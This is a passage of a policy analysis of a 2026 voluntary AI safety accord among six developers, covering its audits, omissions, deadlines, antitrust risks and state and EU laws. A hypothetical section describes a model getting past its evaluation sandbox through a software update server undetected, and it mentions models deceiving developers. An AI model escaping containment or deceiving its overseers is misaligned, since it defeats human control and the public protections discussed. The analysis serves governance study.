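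The third layer is narrower than the word "audit" suggests, because the auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", which presumably means as the company intended. If a developer decides to check its agents' internet traffic once a week and does so every Monday, the control is operating as intended, even though an agent could spend six days inside a hospital's network before anyone looked. An auditor might well criticise the schedule, but the company could still claim that its control had passed.

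The companies' promise is also weakly worded. A former official of the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States points out that the signatories only "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers (*Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, excerpted in Homeland Security News Wire). Government lawyers would strike both words from a binding agreement because nobody can show that a company has broken a promise worded this way. The signatories use "will" only when they promise to "meet regularly to establish standards and best practices".

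This reading is mostly right but slightly too harsh, because the signatories also wrote that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not the law requires it. A company that never hired an auditor would clearly have broken that promise, but one that hired an auditor and gave it almost nothing to examine probably would not have.

The signatories also wrote that "over time" it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The companies that made voluntary commitments to President Biden in 2023 went further, treating their promises as a stopgap until regulation.

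### What the six companies left out

The signatories set no threshold at which a model becomes too dangerous to release. All six had already promised in the Seoul commitments to set their own thresholds. The Accord's main additions to those commitments are the board committee and a firmer role for outside auditors.

The companies also don't have to publish their audit results, and they face no penalties, as PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* notes. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the text provides for no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Two companies could therefore hire different firms to run different tests, and nobody could compare the results even if both published them. Luiza Jarovsky, an AI governance specialist quoted by Nautilus, observed that the text also does not define "alignment" or "robust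 internal controls".

The accord also gives no one outside a company the power to stop a release. Two signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic, had addressed this question a few months earlier in their proposals for federal rules, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares. Under OpenAI's plan, an evaluator could not block a release. Anthropic proposed a system like the one for aircraft, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. Anthropic therefore signed a much weaker text than it had proposed, while OpenAI gave up less of its proposal.

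The Accord also does not address liability. When a journalist asked Trump who should be responsible if an AI agent commits a crime, he talked about the new name "super intelligence" instead, according to Truthout's *Trump Rejects AI Regulation as Tech CEOs Sign Voluntary “Self-Policing” Accord* (2026). Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

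Zuckerberg defended the Accord as "a start" that the whole industry could accept. That is a reasonable argument for a first text, but it also helps explain why the Accord is so thin. The draft needed the agreement of all the leading developers within days, so it could hardly include a power to block releases, which only some of them wanted.

### Who stayed out

Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch but did not sign. Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and Alex Karp of Palantir, which sells data software to governments, didn't sign either, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft and Amazon's decisions are more surprising because both companies had made the White House commitments of 2023 and the Seoul commitments. It isn't clear why they didn't sign this time.

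No company seems to have joined since. The administration met with the same six companies in December, with SpaceX representing xAI, which it now owns. No Chinese or European developer has signed, so the Accord does not cover several companies that publish powerful models for anyone to download.

The six signatories wrote that "every company" is responsible for developing its technology safely, and referred to companies that deploy frontier models as well as those that train them. The law firm Crowell & Moring points out in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that far more companies deploy models than train them. This wording might cover a bank that builds a customer service agent on another company's model, even though the bank did not sign the accord.

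Companies outside the Accord have little reason to sign it, because the signatories withhold no benefit from outsiders. Microsoft also faced no obvious penalty for staying out. Nine days after the lunch, Trump gave Nadella a national medal, although the administration suspended Microsoft from a visa programme the same day in a dispute over foreign workers, according to The Straits Times' *Trump secures US$2.4 billion AI pledge as he honours tech executives*.

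### The task force and its target dates

On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it, and its members include Vice President J.D. Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The task force has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI.

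Crowell & Moring also lists Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), among its leaders. His position is somewhat awkward because he is now helping to run the policy of letting the companies regulate themselves, and an FTC official had confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The FTC is also one of the few federal bodies that could enforce parts of the Accord indirectly, because it polices deceptive claims.

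The Accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December, members of the task force met the six companies, and the White House announced some deadlines, according to a Reuters report in CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls. They "will aim" to have a board committee meet by the same date to review compliance.

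The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) calls these deadlines firm. That seems too strong for the board meeting, which is only an aim, and there is no penalty for missing any of the dates. Still, a named task with a date is much easier to check than "robust internal controls". The Paris deadline for safety frameworks seems to have prompted several developers to act, and most of the six will probably meet these dates too.

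Some of this requires very little work. Many developers already have internal safety teams, as Crowell & Moring notes, so forming one may mean redescribing an existing team. Hiring an auditor is a bigger step for a company that has never used one. The auditor is also due a month before the minimum standards, so the auditor may have to agree on its task before anyone has settled what the controls should achieve.

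At the meeting, the task force and the companies also repeated the government's view that recent discoveries by AI companies pose no "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and private messages. Under the Accord, companies should monitor their models' cybersecurity capabilities, but the text does not cover how a developer should handle such a discovery, including whom to warn first.

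### A failed control ten days before a release

In a hypothetical case, one of the six companies plans to release a model on 20 March 2027. On 10 March, its auditor tests the barrier that keeps the model off the internet during evaluations. In 4 of 200 runs, the model gets past the barrier through a software update server, and the monitoring system raises no alarm.

Under the Accord, the auditor's report goes to the board committee. The internal team would probably also learn of the problem, since its job is to make sure somebody fixes it. But the company has no duty to tell the government, the other five signatories, the owners of the update server or the public. The auditor's contract with the company probably forbids it to disclose its findings to any of them.

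The committee must ensure that the company fixes the problem, but the signatories set no deadline and did not require a fix before release. Management can therefore argue that the fault affects only the test environment, release the model on 20 March and repair the barrier in May. The committee could object, and a board can overrule its managers even without the accord. But the committee could also accept management's argument without breaking the promise as written.

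The auditor cannot block the release, and the company that hired it can replace it the following year. The auditor could resign in protest, which might attract attention if the resignation became public. A careful company would delay the release, and the Accord would have helped by ensuring that someone checked the model. The Accord does much less to restrain a company that is careless or fears losing customers to a rival's release the same week.

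The most serious legal consequence might come from company law. Several signatories are incorporated in Delaware, where shareholders can sue directors who consciously ignore warnings about a central risk to the business. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, shareholders sued the directors for failing to oversee safety, and the case settled for $237.5 million in 2021. If the model later broke into a hospital by the same route, the auditor's report would be evidence that the committee had known about the danger. The fourth layer could have some legal effect, even though the Accord has none. But shareholders could sue only after the harm, and a company can reduce its legal risk by having its lawyers commission the audit and claiming that the results are confidential.

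### When cooperation on safety becomes collusion

The promise to meet regularly may also raise antitrust concerns, Crowell & Moring warns, because six competitors will discuss how to build and release their products. Plaintiffs had already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

The main American antitrust law, the Sherman Act of 1890, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output as illegal regardless of any benefits. For most other agreements, including many technical standards, courts weigh the benefits against the harm to competition.

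If the six companies agree on a common test for whether a model can help make a nerve agent, a court would probably treat it as a technical standard, and each company could still release what it liked. If they agree that none of them will release a more powerful model for six months, they are limiting output, which is much closer to what a classic cartel does. An agreement to release only models that pass the common test falls in between. It could protect the public, but it could also protect the six from a smaller competitor that can't afford the test.

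That danger exists even when a standard is about safety. In the 1980s, makers of steel conduit, the tubing that holds electrical wires in buildings, recruited people to join a standards association and vote against allowing plastic conduit in its electrical code. They argued that plastic was a fire risk. In 1988 the Supreme Court held that the leading company, Allied Tube, could be liable for this.

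A company defending an agreed slowdown would argue that competition makes AI unsafe. American courts have been unreceptive to such arguments. In 1978 a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by claiming that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court replied that Congress had already chosen competition, and an association could not avoid the law by arguing that competition was harmful. The argument for an AI slowdown is much the same, although the possible harm is far greater.

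Trump's presence at the signing gives the companies little protection from antitrust law. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled against oil companies that had pushed up petrol prices, despite their claim that federal officials had encouraged them. Officials cannot exempt a scheme from that law merely by approving of it.

The plaintiffs in the pacing suits must show that the companies agreed to slow down, not just that several executives said publicly that slowing down would be wise. Altman's promise to match Amodei on embedded evaluators comes closer to an agreement, but evaluators do not by themselves reduce output. A company may also hold back a model on its own, as OpenAI did in September when it announced that safety concerns had led it not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The Accord contains no promise to slow down, which makes it much safer under antitrust law than the proposals of two weeks earlier.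 Antitrust risk may be one reason for the omission, but there is no direct evidence of this.

Competitors can also collude to keep safety standards low. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The "minimum internal standards" due in January deserve scrutiny because the six companies could set a low minimum and agree not to exceed it, which would harm the public and probably break the law.

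Companies can reduce their antitrust risk in several ways without a change in the law. They can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue, although the answer does not bind private plaintiffs. They can leave the standards to an independent body, which makes it harder for them to rig the rules. The government can also approve a voluntary agreement between companies under the Defense Production Act, which gives them a defence against antitrust suits. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power for medical supplies in 2020, but the administration does not appear to have used it for the Accord.

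Congress could also exempt safety agreements between developers from antitrust law, perhaps only those for sharing information on dangers, for which the Frontier Model Forum has already requested clearer protection. A wider exemption for slowdowns would be riskier, since companies could use it to protect their profits. A law that limits each company directly would be cleaner, because the companies would then not need an agreement. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett included this option in their 2023 proposal that developers pause certain work after a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities.

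### What binding rules already require

The six companies already face binding rules in Europe and in some American states. The European Union's AI Act covers developers that sell general-purpose models there and places extra duties on those with the most capable models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to the largest frontier developers.

| | Accord | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
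|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | September 2026 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Reporting of serious incidents to government | None | Within 2 to 15 days under the code | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Publication | None | Summaries where necessary under the code | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Safety framework |
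| Maximum fine | None | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeated violations |

The EU rules are the strictest. Developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Companies may sign a code of practice to show how they comply, and the code contains the details. Signatories must decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable and proceed only if the model stays within it. They must normally also bring in outside evaluators and give the European Commission's AI Office a report on the model by the time it is released. The Commission can require a developer to restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it.

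In the example of the failed barrier, the AI Office should therefore learn of the auditor's findings if they form part of the model's safety evaluation. It could ask questions and, in a serious case, act against the release in Europe. But companies can decline to sign the code and show compliance another way. Meta refused to sign it in July 2025, fourteen months before its chief executive drafted the Accord.

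California would probably not receive an incident report about the failed barrier. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, or in some cases if the model deceives its developer in a way that increases catastrophic risk. A model's escape from a test environment might not qualify on its own. The developer must still publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment when it releases the model, state how far outsiders took part, and avoid materially misleading statements about those risks.

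SB 53 could also make part of the Accord enforceable, because it requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks. If one of the six companies promises in its framework that an outside auditor will check its controls before every release, California could fine it for skipping the audit. The company can avoid this by leaving the promise out of its framework or removing it later.

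SB 53 does not require outside audits, but Illinois now requires safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring. In autumn 2026, California adopted laws that create a process for validating AI auditors. This addresses the question of who is competent and independent enough to do the audits, which the six companies left open.

The proposed FRONTIER Act, which Congress was still considering in late October, would cover much the same matters as the Accord. Crowell & Moring describes the Act's main elements as internal risk management, strong corporate governance and independent third-party evaluation.

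### Does the Accord prepare legislation or displace it?

The Accord may lead to binding rules. Its signatories accepted in writing that codifying the four layers may make sense, so they would find it awkward to call mandatory audits unworkable. By early 2027 they should have auditors, board committees and some common standards. Legislators could copy these into law at little extra cost to the companies, as California did with safety frameworks. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering making the framework binding.

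Trump's statements suggest the opposite. He said before the signing that "self-regulation is very important". The Straits Times reports that he has dismissed AI safety concerns as a hoax and warned that tougher restrictions would make the United States lose to China. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The researcher Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the industry, read the Accord as an agreement by the companies "not to be regulated".

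The administration's earlier actions are better evidence than these remarks, but they are mixed. Crowell & Moring sees the Accord as a shift from Trump's June order on voluntary government testing to a lighter approach. However, the June scheme was already hard for outsiders to judge. In August the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, criticised the administration after Axios reported that it would keep an updated version of the testing framework secret. The public therefore cannot tell whether federal officials would catch what a company's own auditor missed.

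The Accord's greatest risk is to state law. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress adopt preemption, meaning that federal law would override state law (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026, *Takeaways from the White House’s Framework for Artificial Intelligence*). The Accord is voluntary and cannot override state law itself, but supporters of preemption can use it to argue that the leading companies already have a national system of audits and that state rules only duplicate it.

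There is little sign so far that the Accord has displaced any law. California went ahead with its rules on auditors, and the European rules remain in force. If the FRONTIER Act fails, that would not show that the Accord was to blame, because the president opposed new regulation before he signed the Accord. The Accord seems more likely to affect what a federal law contains than whether Congress passes one. If Congress made the four layers mandatory and added publication and penalties, the Accord would have served as a first draft of the law. If Congress overrode the state laws and left the four layers voluntary, the six companies would have fewer legal duties in the United States than before they signed.
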